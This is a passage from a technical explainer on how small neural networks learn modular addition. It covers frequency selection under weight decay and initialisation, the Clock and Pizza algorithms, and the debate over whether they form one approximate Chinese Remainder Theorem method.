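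Experiments match the theorem's predictions when they meet its conditions. Morwani and colleagues trained a squaring network on addition modulo 71 and found that its margin approached the predicted maximum, with every frequency present. A study by He and colleagues compared hand-built networks for addition modulo 23, each with 128 neurons of equal strength. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four, and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

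But the result depends on how we measure the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues cube the length of each neuron's list of weights and add up the cubes. Doubling all of a squaring neuron's weights multiplies both its cube and its output by eight, so a wave of a given height adds the same amount to the total however many neurons share it. Spreading the total height over all 56 frequencies therefore doesn't increase this measure. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared weights instead, and whether spreading increases that penalty depends on the architecture.

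In a network with one-hot inputs and neurons that set negative inputs to zero, the height of a wave in the logits is roughly the scale of the input weights times the scale of the output weights. The smallest sum of squares of these scales that gives a height h is proportional to h, so two half-height waves require the same total as one full wave. A trainable embedding adds a third factor. The smallest sum of squares then grows only as h to the power 2/3, so two half-height waves require 26% more than one full wave. Without an embedding, the main network's five frequencies would need about twice the sum of squares that all 56 would need for the same guaranteed lead, but with an embedding, the five would need about 27% less than the 56.

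This estimate is rough because it assumes that each wave has its own share of the weights in every layer, and it compares finished networks without accounting for how training reaches them. But it fits the otherwise puzzling drop from all frequencies to a few that McCracken and colleagues saw when they added an embedding or a second layer of neurons. Training networks with embeddings under a penalty that doesn't grow as the network uses more frequencies would test the estimate directly.

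Ding and colleagues provide evidence that weight decay prunes the frequencies. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, with a trainable embedding of 128 numbers and two layers of 100 neurons. Of the 29 possible frequencies, three to five remained in the embedding after training, and the others shrank almost to zero. Fewer frequencies remained with stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, every frequency remained, but the network failed to generalise. More frequencies remained in wider embeddings, which the cost estimate does not explain. Ding and colleagues compare the embedding's width to the resources of an ecosystem, where more resources let more species coexist, but the analogy does not provide a mechanism.

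Weight decay can also eliminate whole neurons. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies would take off within a time inversely proportional to the weight decay. In their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each concentrated on one frequency. If few enough neurons survive, some frequencies will be missing by chance.

### How well do the initial weights predict the survivors?

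Ding and colleagues also measured how well the initial embedding predicts which frequencies survive. They define a frequency's signal as its squared strength in that embedding. For a random embedding of this width, signals typically differ from their average by only about 9%, so no frequency starts far ahead. They generated 10 initial embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the training data and the other initial weights. A frequency's initial signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived.

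To test whether a frequency's initial strength affects its survival, rather than just correlating with it, the researchers strengthened or weakened one frequency in an initial embedding and then trained as usual. A frequency much stronger than the others almost always survived, and one much weaker rarely did. This is good evidence that the initial embedding helps determine which frequencies the network keeps. Other factors matter too, since networks with identical initial embeddings often kept different frequencies.

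How quickly a frequency's signal changes at the start of training also matters. Weight decay shrinks all signals at first, and those that shrink more slowly are more likely to survive. A simple classifier using both the initial signal and its change at the fourth step separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. But if at most five of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting that a frequency will disappear is right at least 83% of the time, so the classifier added little unless the examples were balanced between the two groups.

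The surviving frequencies also depend on one another. Ding and colleagues identified a trained network's two strongest frequencies, removed all the others from its initial embedding and trained it again. The network learned the task with those two, reaching a loss of about 10⁻⁷. When they kept only the strongest, training brought back others and ended with four. When they kept two frequencies at random, the network had trouble learning the task, and at least three were present at the end. A random pair may just have been a poor starting point, but the result also fits the earlier point about margins, that a frequency's usefulness depends on which wrong answers the other waves leave with scores close to the correct answer's. The lottery inside a single neuron doesn't include this effect, because it treats the frequencies as independent.

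### When the inputs or their order favour a frequency

The symmetry argument also suggests that we can stop the seed from deciding the frequencies by representing the numbers in a way that relabelling would change. One-hot vectors treat all numbers alike, and they contain every frequency at equal strength. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) studied other inputs. They chose a list of p values as a template and represented the number a by shifting the template a places. Their network had one layer of squaring neurons and very small initial weights, and its task was to output the template shifted a + b places.

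One experiment used p = 20 and a template that contained only the frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, and the loss fell in a separate step each time. The paper's theory explains this order. At first all neurons produce almost no output, and each slowly turns towards the wave that would reduce the error most, which is the strongest in the template. A group of neurons then grows quickly and learns that wave. Once the network reproduces the wave, it no longer contributes to the error, and the remaining neurons turn towards the next strongest. A lower bound on the waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times as long.

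With such a template, the seed has almost no influence on which frequency comes first. One-hot vectors are the special case in which all the strengths are equal, so the theory gives no order and the random initial weights break the tie. This helps resolve the apparent conflict with Morwani and colleagues, whose theorem describes the network with the best margin but not the path training takes, which Kunin and colleagues describe. In both theories, the network ends up with every frequency in its inputs, unlike the networks with embeddings.

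The order of the training examples can also break the symmetry. With ordinary shuffling, every order is as likely as its relabelled version, so no frequency has an advantage. LeDoux used a fixed order that relabelling would change. In the experiment modulo 9,973, the order that led to the fastest generalisation sorted the pairs by the first number's remainder after division by 99, so numbers that differ by 99 appeared close together in every epoch.

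All the seeds shared the same main frequency, 101, which was identifiable within the first three epochs. This value closely matches the order of the examples. A wave of frequency 101 repeats every 9,973/101 = 98.7 numbers, so numbers 99 apart fall at almost the same point on its circle. With 4,986 possible frequencies, a coincidence is very unlikely. The symmetry argument also implies that multiplying all the numbers by some u, while keeping the examples in the corresponding order, should change the main frequency in a predictable way.

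LeDoux explains the effect through the interaction of consecutive training steps. Training on one batch of examples moves the weights, and this changes the direction in which the next batch pushes them. To a first approximation, the change is

−ηHg

where η is the step size, g is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the loss) for the earlier batch, and H describes how the later batch's gradient varies as the weights move. These changes largely cancel under reshuffling, but they can accumulate when the order is the same in every epoch. LeDoux compared the actual updates with those from reshuffled versions of the same data, and attributed about 85% of the size of each epoch's total gradient to the order, even under ordinary shuffling. So the order has a large effect on individual updates in either case, but only a fixed order makes that effect consistent.

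A consistent effect can hurt learning. When the examples were sorted by their answers, the network never learned the rule. A random order that stayed fixed throughout training, however, worked almost as well as the sorted order based on 99. The seed sets this random order, so it could influence the frequencies through the order as well as through the initial weights.

These effects are probably much weaker in the usual experiments. LeDoux designed the main experiment to have too few training pairs for ordinary shuffling to succeed. When networks trained on 26.5% of the pairs modulo 97, they generalised with or without shuffling. Fixed orders were only about 20% faster, and that comparison used a single seed. Order had no role in Nanda and colleagues' runs, so the differences between those runs must come from the initial weights and the choice of training pairs.

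## How do Clock and Pizza differ, and does the seed choose between them?

The initial weights help determine which frequencies a network uses, and might also determine what it does with its waves. Nanda and colleagues' transformers all seemed to multiply them, which is the Clock method. Zhong and colleagues found that a small change to the transformer produces networks that add just as accurately but seem to average the two inputs. They named this method the Pizza because it uses the inside of the circle as well as its edge.

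The networks add modulo 59, and each trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible questions. Much of the paper compares two one-layer networks. Model A, the Pizza, has constant attention, so it always passes on both inputs in equal amounts. Model B, the Clock, is an ordinary transformer, whose attention learns how much of each input to pass on for each question. One sentence in the paper swaps these two labels. Both models place the numbers on circles and answer every question correctly.

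### Averaging instead of multiplying

For example, modulo 12 at frequency 1, the numbers sit as they do on a clock face. To add 1 and 5, the Clock adds their angles and gets 6. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the straight line between 1 and 5. Seen from the centre, this midpoint lies towards 3 o'clock, and doubling that angle gives 6. The pair 8 and 10 also has the answer 6, but its midpoint lies on the opposite side, towards 9 o'clock. Doubling that angle also gives 6, because 18 − 12 = 6. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, and each answer has its own line.

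For a general frequency k, let w = 2πk/p as before. The midpoint of the two inputs' points is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) )

The part in brackets is a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The factor in front depends only on how far apart the inputs are. It is 1 when they are equal and shrinks to zero as they approach opposite sides of the circle. When it is negative, the midpoint lies on the other side of the centre from that point, which makes no difference once the angle is doubled.

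The network still has to double the angle. Write t for the half-angle w(a + b)/2. The textbook formula, cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t, needs squares, which neurons that set negative inputs to zero can't compute exactly. A pair of such neurons can compute an absolute value, though, because |x| is x with its negative part removed plus −x with its negative part removed. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values are nearly enough:

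|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides equal 1 at 0°, zero at 45° and −1 at 90°, and in between they never differ by more than 0.17. Applied to the midpoint's two coordinates, this step gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b)). The same step with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. The network can then score each answer c with a weighted sum, just as the Clock does, and the two methods' logits at one frequency are

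Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The outputs of Clock and Pizza both peak at the right answer, but the Pizza's extra factor reduces the height of the whole wave when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor of cos(w(a − b)/2) appears in any linear combination of the inputs' sines and cosines that treats the two inputs alike. If a network adds the inputs before its neurons act on them, every neuron's input therefore has this factor. Zhong and colleagues identify a Pizza by this factor rather than by any particular arrangement of neurons.

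### How the neurons double the angle

Trained networks don't use the simple recipe with four absolute values. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of a network with no attention and two layers of neurons. In the first layer, 44 neurons served one of the circles. Their weights differed from neuron to neuron and looked irregular, but as the input's angle t went around the circle, a weighted sum of their outputs closely followed 8cos(2t + 2), a wave that completes two cycles each time the input goes around once.

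*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the outputs of many different neurons add up to such a clean wave. The paper studies one-layer transformers with constant attention, again modulo 59. A neuron with phase φ receives a wave proportional to cos(t + φ) and outputs zero when that input is negative. Its output weight for answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), so the output phase is twice the input phase, as in He and colleagues' simpler networks.

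Now fix one question and one answer, and let φ run around the full circle. The product of a neuron's output and its weight traces a curve, and each neuron supplies the curve's height at its own phase. Adding up the neurons is then like estimating the area under the curve from a row of thin rectangles, which is how one integrates numerically. The exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(t + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

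where φ goes from −π to π. The right-hand side is the wave that the network needs. This account also explains the absolute value. If the midpoint lies on the other side of the centre, every neuron's input changes sign, which has the same effect as shifting every φ by half a turn. That shifts 2φ by a full turn, so the area stays the same.

The estimate is accurate in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, which had key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. For frequency 12, the phases of neighbouring neurons were about 3° apart on average, and across the four frequencies the sum differed from the true area by 3–5%. Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on this error from the weights alone. The limit was 48–70%, much higher than the actual error but low enough to guarantee that the area formula is more accurate than assuming that these neurons contribute nothing.

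They then trained 150 more networks with the same settings, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the train-test split. The account held for most of the 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output. In another 27, fewer than 10 of the 512 neurons had different ones. Among the first 100, the doubled phases fitted well at every key frequency in 78 networks, and the phases were spread roughly evenly in 54. So when the attention is constant, most seeds lead to the same method, though some networks carry it out more neatly than others. The remaining 24 networks are less clear, and Yip and colleagues do not work out what method they use.

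### Inputs on opposite sides of the circle

A Pizza works poorly when its inputs are opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't show whether the answer is 8 or 10. With a prime modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs are nearly so.

Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose its two inputs differ by 26, as 30 and 4 do. At frequency 17 they are 17 × 26/59 = 7.49 turns apart, which puts them almost exactly half a turn from each other. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is then 0.03, so this circle contributes almost nothing. The factor is 0.53 at frequency 3, where the inputs are about a third of a turn apart, and 0.34 at frequency 44, so those two circles can still determine the right answer.

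If the three waves have equal heights before the factor applies, the right answer scores only about 0.07 higher than the next-best answer for these inputs, compared with 1.06 when the inputs are equal. In a Clock with the same frequencies, the gap would be 1.06 in both cases. With a gap of 0.07, even slight imperfections in the waves could change the answer.

To expose the weak spots, Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding to the two directions that describe one circle, left the rest of the network unchanged, and tested it on every question. Model A answered 32.8% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, Model B was right on every question and Model A on 91.4%, though elsewhere the paper gives 99.7% for Model A's three main circles. These results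 are strong evidence that the two networks work differently, because the Pizza formula predicts which questions Model A should tend to get wrong when circles are removed.

Model A also has a way of covering its weak spots. For each of the three main circles, its embedding contains another circle at twice the frequency. The midpoint on this second circle is already at the full angle of the sum, so no doubling is necessary. Read with a minus sign, it contributes

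−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

to the logit, where w still belongs to the main circle. When the inputs are opposite on the main circle, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the second circle contributes at full strength just where the first contributes nothing. It has a cost, since for equal inputs it works against the right answer, and so it must stay weaker than the main circle.

Zhong and colleagues call these extra circles "accompanying pizzas". They matter more early in training. In a network trained for 600 epochs, removing one circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. In the finished Model A, removing all three lowered it only from 100% to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that weight decay gradually prunes these circles.

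The extra frequencies also explain an odd result in Yip and colleagues' network. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though the network adds the inputs before its neurons act, which should produce logits that follow the Pizza formula. A neuron that sets negative inputs to zero outputs x/2 + |x|/2. When Yip and colleagues kept only the absolute-value half, the Pizza formula explained 99% and the Clock formula 85%. The other half supplies the correction at twice the frequency, which evens out the heights of the waves. This is how a network can follow the Pizza's steps and still produce logits close to the Clock's. The correction may have remained larger than in Model A because their networks had much weaker weight decay.

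### Two ways to tell them apart

To classify large numbers of networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects of small changes to the two inputs' embeddings. For a question (a, b) and an answer c, one list records how the logit for c responds to a small change in each direction of a's embedding, and a second list does the same for b. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity of the two lists, averaged over many choices of a, b and c. It is 1 if the lists always point the same way. In a Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so changing either has the same effect. In a Clock, the effect of changing a's embedding depends on b's embedding, because the network multiplies them.

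Distance irrelevance measures how much of the variation in the right answer's logit is unrelated to the difference a − b. It is the standard deviation of that logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all 59 differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference determines the logit almost completely, as the Pizza formula predicts. Zhong and colleagues found that Pizzas typically score between 0 and 0.5 and Clocks between 0.5 and 1.

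| | Model A (Pizza) | Model B (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The formulas can also be tested against Model A's logits. With one circle kept at a time, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. The 99% is the more informative figure because the two formulas differ only by a factor that averages about 0.64, so the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza's logits. The 75% is therefore not evidence that Model A is partly a Clock.

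Each measure has a limitation. Model A's high gradient symmetricity follows almost directly from its architecture. Constant attention adds the two embeddings before they reach any neuron, apart from one extra copy of b's embedding that bypasses the attention, so no seed could make such a network very asymmetric. Distance irrelevance is a ratio, so it ignores how much the logits vary in total. A network whose logits hardly vary could score as a Pizza if that small variation depends on a − b.

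A high distance irrelevance doesn't prove that a network multiplies with attention. Zhong and colleagues trained networks that have no attention and place the two embeddings side by side instead of adding them, and these usually scored very high on distance irrelevance. When they isolated the circles in one of these networks, it gave a pattern similar but not identical to the Clock's.

### What attention and width decide

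Models A and B are the two ends of a scale called the attention rate. At rate 0 the attention is constant, at rate 1 it is entirely learned, and in between the network uses a weighted mixture of the two. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with random attention rates between 0 and 1. In one set of runs every network had width 128, so each embedding was a list of 128 numbers. In another, the width also varied at random between 32 and 512. They discarded runs that had not reached 100% accuracy on the held-out questions after 20,000 epochs.

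At a fixed width, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock over a fairly narrow range of attention rates. This makes sense because the Clock needs to multiply, and learned attention is the part of the transformer best suited to that. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks, and the boundary between the two algorithms was nearly a straight line in the plot of rate against width. Zhong and colleagues suggest that width has this effect because a wider network gains more from its linear layers, which carry longer lists of numbers, than from its attention, which still multiplies each input by a single number per head. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

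The pattern also appeared with a smoother kind of neuron, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input. So within this family of networks, the choice of architecture strongly influences which method a network learns. But no choice of width or attention rate can favour frequency 14 over frequency 35.

### Networks that are neither

The map of Clocks and Pizzas leaves out most of the networks. Zhong and colleagues included a run only if its embedding formed clean circles, which happened in 34.31% of the one-layer runs and in between 6% and 12% of runs with two, three or four layers. Other embeddings formed a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left it to later work to explain how these networks add.

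Their criterion is strict, however. They take the four directions in which the embedding varies most and measure how much of the variation along each one a single wave can explain. A network counts as circular if the average is at least 99.5%. If a network has two perfect circles of almost equal size, the directions of greatest variation are poorly defined, and each may mix both frequencies. This lowers the score even though the network uses only waves. Some of the excluded networks could be ordinary Clocks or Pizzas of this kind.

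Yip and colleagues' runs give another reason not to conclude that two-thirds of networks work without waves. In their 151 networks, a single frequency explained more than 90% of the variation in most neurons' inputs. They did not measure circularity, and they used constant attention and weaker weight decay, so we can't infer from their results what the excluded networks in the earlier study were doing. But the results show that waves can be the norm across many seeds when the settings are fixed. Nobody can yet say whether the seed or the settings produced the non-circular networks, because both varied from run to run.

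### Same settings, different seeds

In their abstract, Zhong and colleagues attribute the different algorithms to small changes in both the settings and the initial weights. Their experiments support the effect of the settings much better than the effect of the initial weights. The networks in the main runs differed in both attention rate and initial weights, so if a Clock appears next to a Pizza near the boundary, either difference could be responsible.

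The paper comes closest to testing the seed in a small experiment at width 1,024 and attention rate 1. Zhong and colleagues extended the boundary to larger widths and expected that a network this wide could be a Pizza even with fully learned attention. After several tries they found one, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The settings were the same each time, so some chance factor must have differed between tries. But the paper doesn't describe the unsuccessful tries, and those networks may not have been Clocks. If only about a third of such runs give clean circles, it would take about three tries on average to get a circular network of any type.

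Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence about the seed's role in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. This evidence doesn't depend on their claim that Clock and Pizza are really one algorithm, which the next section examines. They trained 703 networks of each of four types on addition modulo 59, with the settings fixed within each type, and calculated both measures. For gradient symmetricity, they used every combination of a, b and c instead of a random sample of 100.

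Networks with fully learned attention scored across a wide range on both measures, from close to networks that simply add the two embeddings to close to networks that keep them side by side. Some of their scores overlapped with those of constant-attention networks, so neither measure could always identify which type of attention a network had. The learned-attention networks all had the same settings, so the differences among them must come from the seed or from other chance effects, such as rounding. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues link a network's place in the range partly to how unequally its neurons treat the two inputs.

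The type of attention still mattered. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the two groups with a statistic that is close to zero when two sets of results have the same distribution. It was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity but only 0.21 for distance irrelevance, so the groups overlapped much more on the second measure. The two groups also had different learning rates and weight decay, so even the 0.78 can't be attributed to attention alone.

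The seed seems to affect how Clock-like a network with learned attention becomes, but it seems to have much less effect when attention is constant. The results look more like a continuous range than two distinct options, and they may depend on the training settings. The weight decay in these runs was a tiny fraction of what Zhong and colleagues used, and the networks trained on small batches, so the order of the examples varied too. To isolate the effect of the initial weights, one could pick a width and an attention rate on the fitted boundary, keep the training set and the order of the examples fixed, and train a few hundred networks.

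Networks can change method during training, which may help explain how the initial weights affect the result. Zhong and colleagues followed a network with fully learned attention that ended as a Clock. Early in training, its logits had a Pizza-like pattern, which gradually faded. The pattern probably appeared because, with small random weights, learned attention gives the two inputs nearly equal shares on every question, so the network starts out close to Model A. It can become a Clock only once its attention has learned to vary with the inputs. If the initial weights affect how soon that happens, some runs could still be partly Pizza when training stops.

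## Are Clock and Pizza really two algorithms?

Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza became the best-known counterexample to universality. If networks trained on the same small addition table can learn different methods, analyzing one network may reveal little about the next. Two groups that share most of their members argue that all these networks use a single algorithm. McCracken and colleagues propose a general description that should fit every network, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compare the networks' first layers directly.

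### Adding by remainders

The general description builds on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks one modular sum into smaller ones. To compute 4 + 5 modulo 6, for example, we can work modulo 2 and modulo 3, since 6 is 2 × 3. Modulo 2 the sum is 0 + 1 = 1, so the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. Modulo 3 the sum is 1 + 2, which leaves 0, so the answer must be 0 or 3. Only 3 is on both lists. The theorem guarantees exactly one such number whenever the smaller moduli have no common factor. Mathematicians call sets like {1, 3, 5} and {0, 3}, whose members all leave the same remainder when divided by the smaller modulus, cosets.

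Waves can do the same job. Modulo 6, a wave of frequency 3 is 1 at even numbers and −1 at odd ones, and a wave of frequency 2 depends only on the remainder after division by 3. Suppose a network scores each answer by adding two such waves, both peaking at the true sum. For 4 + 5, the correct answer, 3, scores 2, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, score 0.5.

A prime modulus has no smaller factors, so at any frequency its numbers all land on different points of the circle. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on a frequency's circle. Modulo 59 at frequency 17, neighbours on the circle differ by 7, because 17 × 7 = 119, which is 1 modulo 59. One approximate coset around 20 is {6, 13, 20, 27, 34}. A neuron that sets negative inputs to zero responds to such a set because a wave is positive along one unbroken half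 of its circle.

The theorem holds only approximately for Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, Model A, whose three main frequencies are 17, 3 and 44. At each of these frequencies, a wave centred on the right answer is positive at 29 of the 59 possible answers. All three waves are positive at nine answers, whereas the exact theorem would leave only one. The nine are the right answer and those 3, 4, 20 or 24 places away from it in either direction. To separate them, the network has to add up the heights of the waves. If each wave peaks at 1, the total is 3 at the right answer and at most 1.94 at the other eight.

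The exact Chinese Remainder Theorem splits a sum modulo n into at most log₂ n smaller sums, because n has at most log₂ n prime factors, each at least 2. The number of frequencies in trained networks with embeddings also grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports nearly the same growth curve for constant and learned attention. The proposed common algorithm, the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, uses about log n frequencies and, for each of them, builds neurons that respond on approximate cosets containing the answer.

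### How much does the common description explain?

The description is easy to satisfy, because any neuron that follows a single wave responds on an approximate coset almost by definition. McCracken and colleagues remark that their proof is simple because the definition is so powerful. The real evidence is their finding that the neurons do follow waves. They fitted waves to the neurons of networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, across a wide range of training settings. In the first layer, the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b described the input of nearly every neuron, and replacing the neurons with their fits usually left accuracy unchanged. In later layers of transformers, the fits also needed waves in a + b.

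McCracken and colleagues fitted the inputs to first-layer neurons with sums of two waves, while Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs with products of waves. Both fits can be right, because cutting off the negative part of a sum of two waves creates products.

The link to the Chinese Remainder Theorem is weaker. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks trained on a composite modulus to learn the exact theorem. For modulus 66, that would require separate components for 2, 3 and 11. Instead, networks often learned only one frequency that divides the modulus, along with others that don't, and the neurons behaved alike for both kinds of frequency. It seems more accurate to say that the networks add up waves until the right answer scores far enough above the others.

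Networks that feed one-hot vectors straight into a single layer of neurons learn every frequency rather than about log n of them, so the logarithmic count also can't be part of an algorithm that all the networks share.

McCracken and colleagues also accept that networks differ in detail and that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. They compare their algorithm to a standard method for searching a network of points, which programmers can write with different data structures. In an appendix, they use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of explanation: what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and what physical parts carry out the solution. They place their common algorithm at the first level. Zhong and colleagues' claim is about the second, so both claims could be true.

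### A disc or a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the networks also match in how they combine the two inputs. They start from the same kind of neuron, which receives

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

where w = 2πk/p as before, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. If every neuron has equal phases, φ₁ = φ₂ = φ, a school identity turns this into

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

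All neurons at that frequency then depend on the same two bracketed quantities. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and over all pairs of inputs the points they define fill a disc.

If the two phases are unrelated, the neurons together depend on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. Each input then has its own circle, and a pair of points, one on each circle, is a point on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

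Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that layers of such neurons form a disc when the phases agree and a torus when the phases are independent. A Clock would form neither shape, because its attention would already have computed the point at angle w(a + b) and the neurons would receive a single circle. These neurons cannot receive that circle, because the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b contains no wave in a + b.

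The theorem covers the two extremes, but the same identities also describe the cases in between. If each neuron's two phases differ by an angle δ, with either sign equally common, then a share sin²(δ/2) of the variation in the neurons' inputs lies outside the disc. When the phases are unrelated, this share averages one half, so each of the four directions carries a quarter of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found about 25% in each direction in a network that concatenates the two embeddings.

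They also downloaded two of the networks Zhong and colleagues had released, a Pizza and a Clock. At the one frequency they examined in each, two directions carried more than 99% of the variation. By the formula, δ is below about 12° in the Clock, so its first layer looks like a Pizza's. This is the most striking evidence for a single algorithm, although it comes from one frequency of one network.

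Fuentes and colleagues' measurements of distortion in Nanda and colleagues' main network, where the Clock was first described, support the same conclusion. A perfect Clock would map tiny circles to circles, giving a Beltrami coefficient of 0. In a Pizza, moving the midpoint outwards moves the output outwards by the same amount, but rotating the midpoint by a small angle rotates the output by twice that angle. A tiny circle therefore becomes an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, with a coefficient of 1/3. The measured median was 0.39, much closer to the Pizza's value. This is only suggestive, because other imperfections in a multiplier could produce a similar number.

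A newer network with learned attention also adds before its neurons act. *Assign and Add (2026)* trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that can define letters before using them, such as b = 17 followed by 14 + b, modulo 59. The attention finds the two numbers to add, and the neurons of the second layer do the arithmetic. Those neurons receive almost exactly the sum of the two numbers' vectors, and this part of the network alone answers 99.94% of the questions correctly. Both numbers pass through the same weights before the network adds them, so their phases must agree, which is the condition for a disc.

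### How close are the two architectures?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues made a larger comparison, covering 2,812 networks. The appendix confirms that there were 703 per architecture, though one sentence in the main text can be read as giving 703 as the total. For each neuron, they found the pair of inputs at which it is most active. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b, and unequal phases move the peak away from that line. They also located the centre of each neuron's activity, which is less sensitive to noise than the peak.

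They again compared the architectures by maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when distributions match. For constant versus learned attention, a figure caption gives 0.0237 for the peaks and 0.0181 for the centres. The appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210 for the same comparison and doesn't explain the difference. The table uses the appendix's values. "Adding" and "side by side" are networks without attention; the first adds the two embeddings and the second keeps them separate.

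| Architectures compared | Peaks | Centres |
|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| Adding and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| Adding and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Learned attention and side by side | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Constant attention and side by side | 0.199 | 0.213 |
| Adding and side by side | 0.289 | 0.261 |

In both versions of the numbers, the two kinds of attention are closer to each other than to anything else. The remaining difference of 0.021 is small but real, since randomly reshuffling the data would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

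Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also measured how far the same neurons' centres lie from the line a = b, with less tidy results. Both attention architectures were further from the adding networks (0.75 and 0.77) than from the side-by-side networks (0.64 and 0.70). The adding networks' neurons all sit exactly on the line, so even a slight spread in another network separates it from them on this measure. Still, the paper's main text describes attention networks and adding networks as nearly the same, while its appendix concludes that the attention networks are far from vector addition.

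Zhong and colleagues' older measures also don't settle whether Clock and Pizza are different algorithms. Gradient symmetricity differs by 0.78 between constant-attention and learned-attention networks, but by 1.27 between constant-attention and plain adding networks. Constant-attention and plain adding networks both add the two embeddings, and the constant-attention network only carries an extra copy of b's embedding. Gradient symmetricity is very sensitive to small asymmetries, so a large difference in it doesn't establish a different algorithm.

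The training settings are a bigger problem for the comparison. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained the learned-attention networks with three times the learning rate and 25 times the weight decay of the constant-attention networks, which may explain some of the remaining gap. The very weak weight decay in both groups could also hide a gap, since stronger weight decay might produce more Clock-like networks. The only direct check on Zhong and colleagues' own Clocks is the single released network. Training both architectures with Zhong and colleagues' settings and repeating the phase measurements would test whether the settings affected the result.

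### Does a shared first layer settle it?

The disc describes only the input to the first neurons, and the rest of the network could still use that input in different ways. Zhong and colleagues based much of their case on the output. When they kept only one circle of the embedding, Model A failed when the two inputs differed by certain predictable amounts, but the accuracy of Model B, their Clock, did not depend on the difference.

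This is hard to explain if Model B relies on a disc alone, because it should then fail when the inputs are opposite each other, as a Pizza does. Some other information must reach the output, possibly from the small part of the variation outside the disc. If δ is 11.5°, this part is only 1% of the variation overall, but for opposite inputs it still gives the neurons a tenth of their peak input. A high percentage of explained variation can hide this, because it mostly reflects pairs whose midpoint is far from the centre.

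The attention may also multiply a little. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that in learned-attention networks, a few first-layer neurons receive a wave in a + b as well as the two simple waves, as expected from the Clock. Because only a few neurons do, they describe attention as a weak source of multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had found products in their main network's attention at two of five frequencies. One could test both explanations by keeping one circle in a Clock network, removing the disc's two directions from the neurons' input, and checking which questions the network still answers correctly.

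Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also followed the shapes through deeper networks, with 100 seeds for each depth from one to three layers. They identified each shape by counting its holes, since a disc has none, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. With either kind of attention, the first layer was usually a disc, and later layers were discs or circles. Side-by-side networks went straight from a torus to a circle. The method can miss small holes, and every disc in the logits that they checked by hand was misidentified. The final circle is also weak evidence for a shared method, because any network that scores answers with waves in a + b should end with one.

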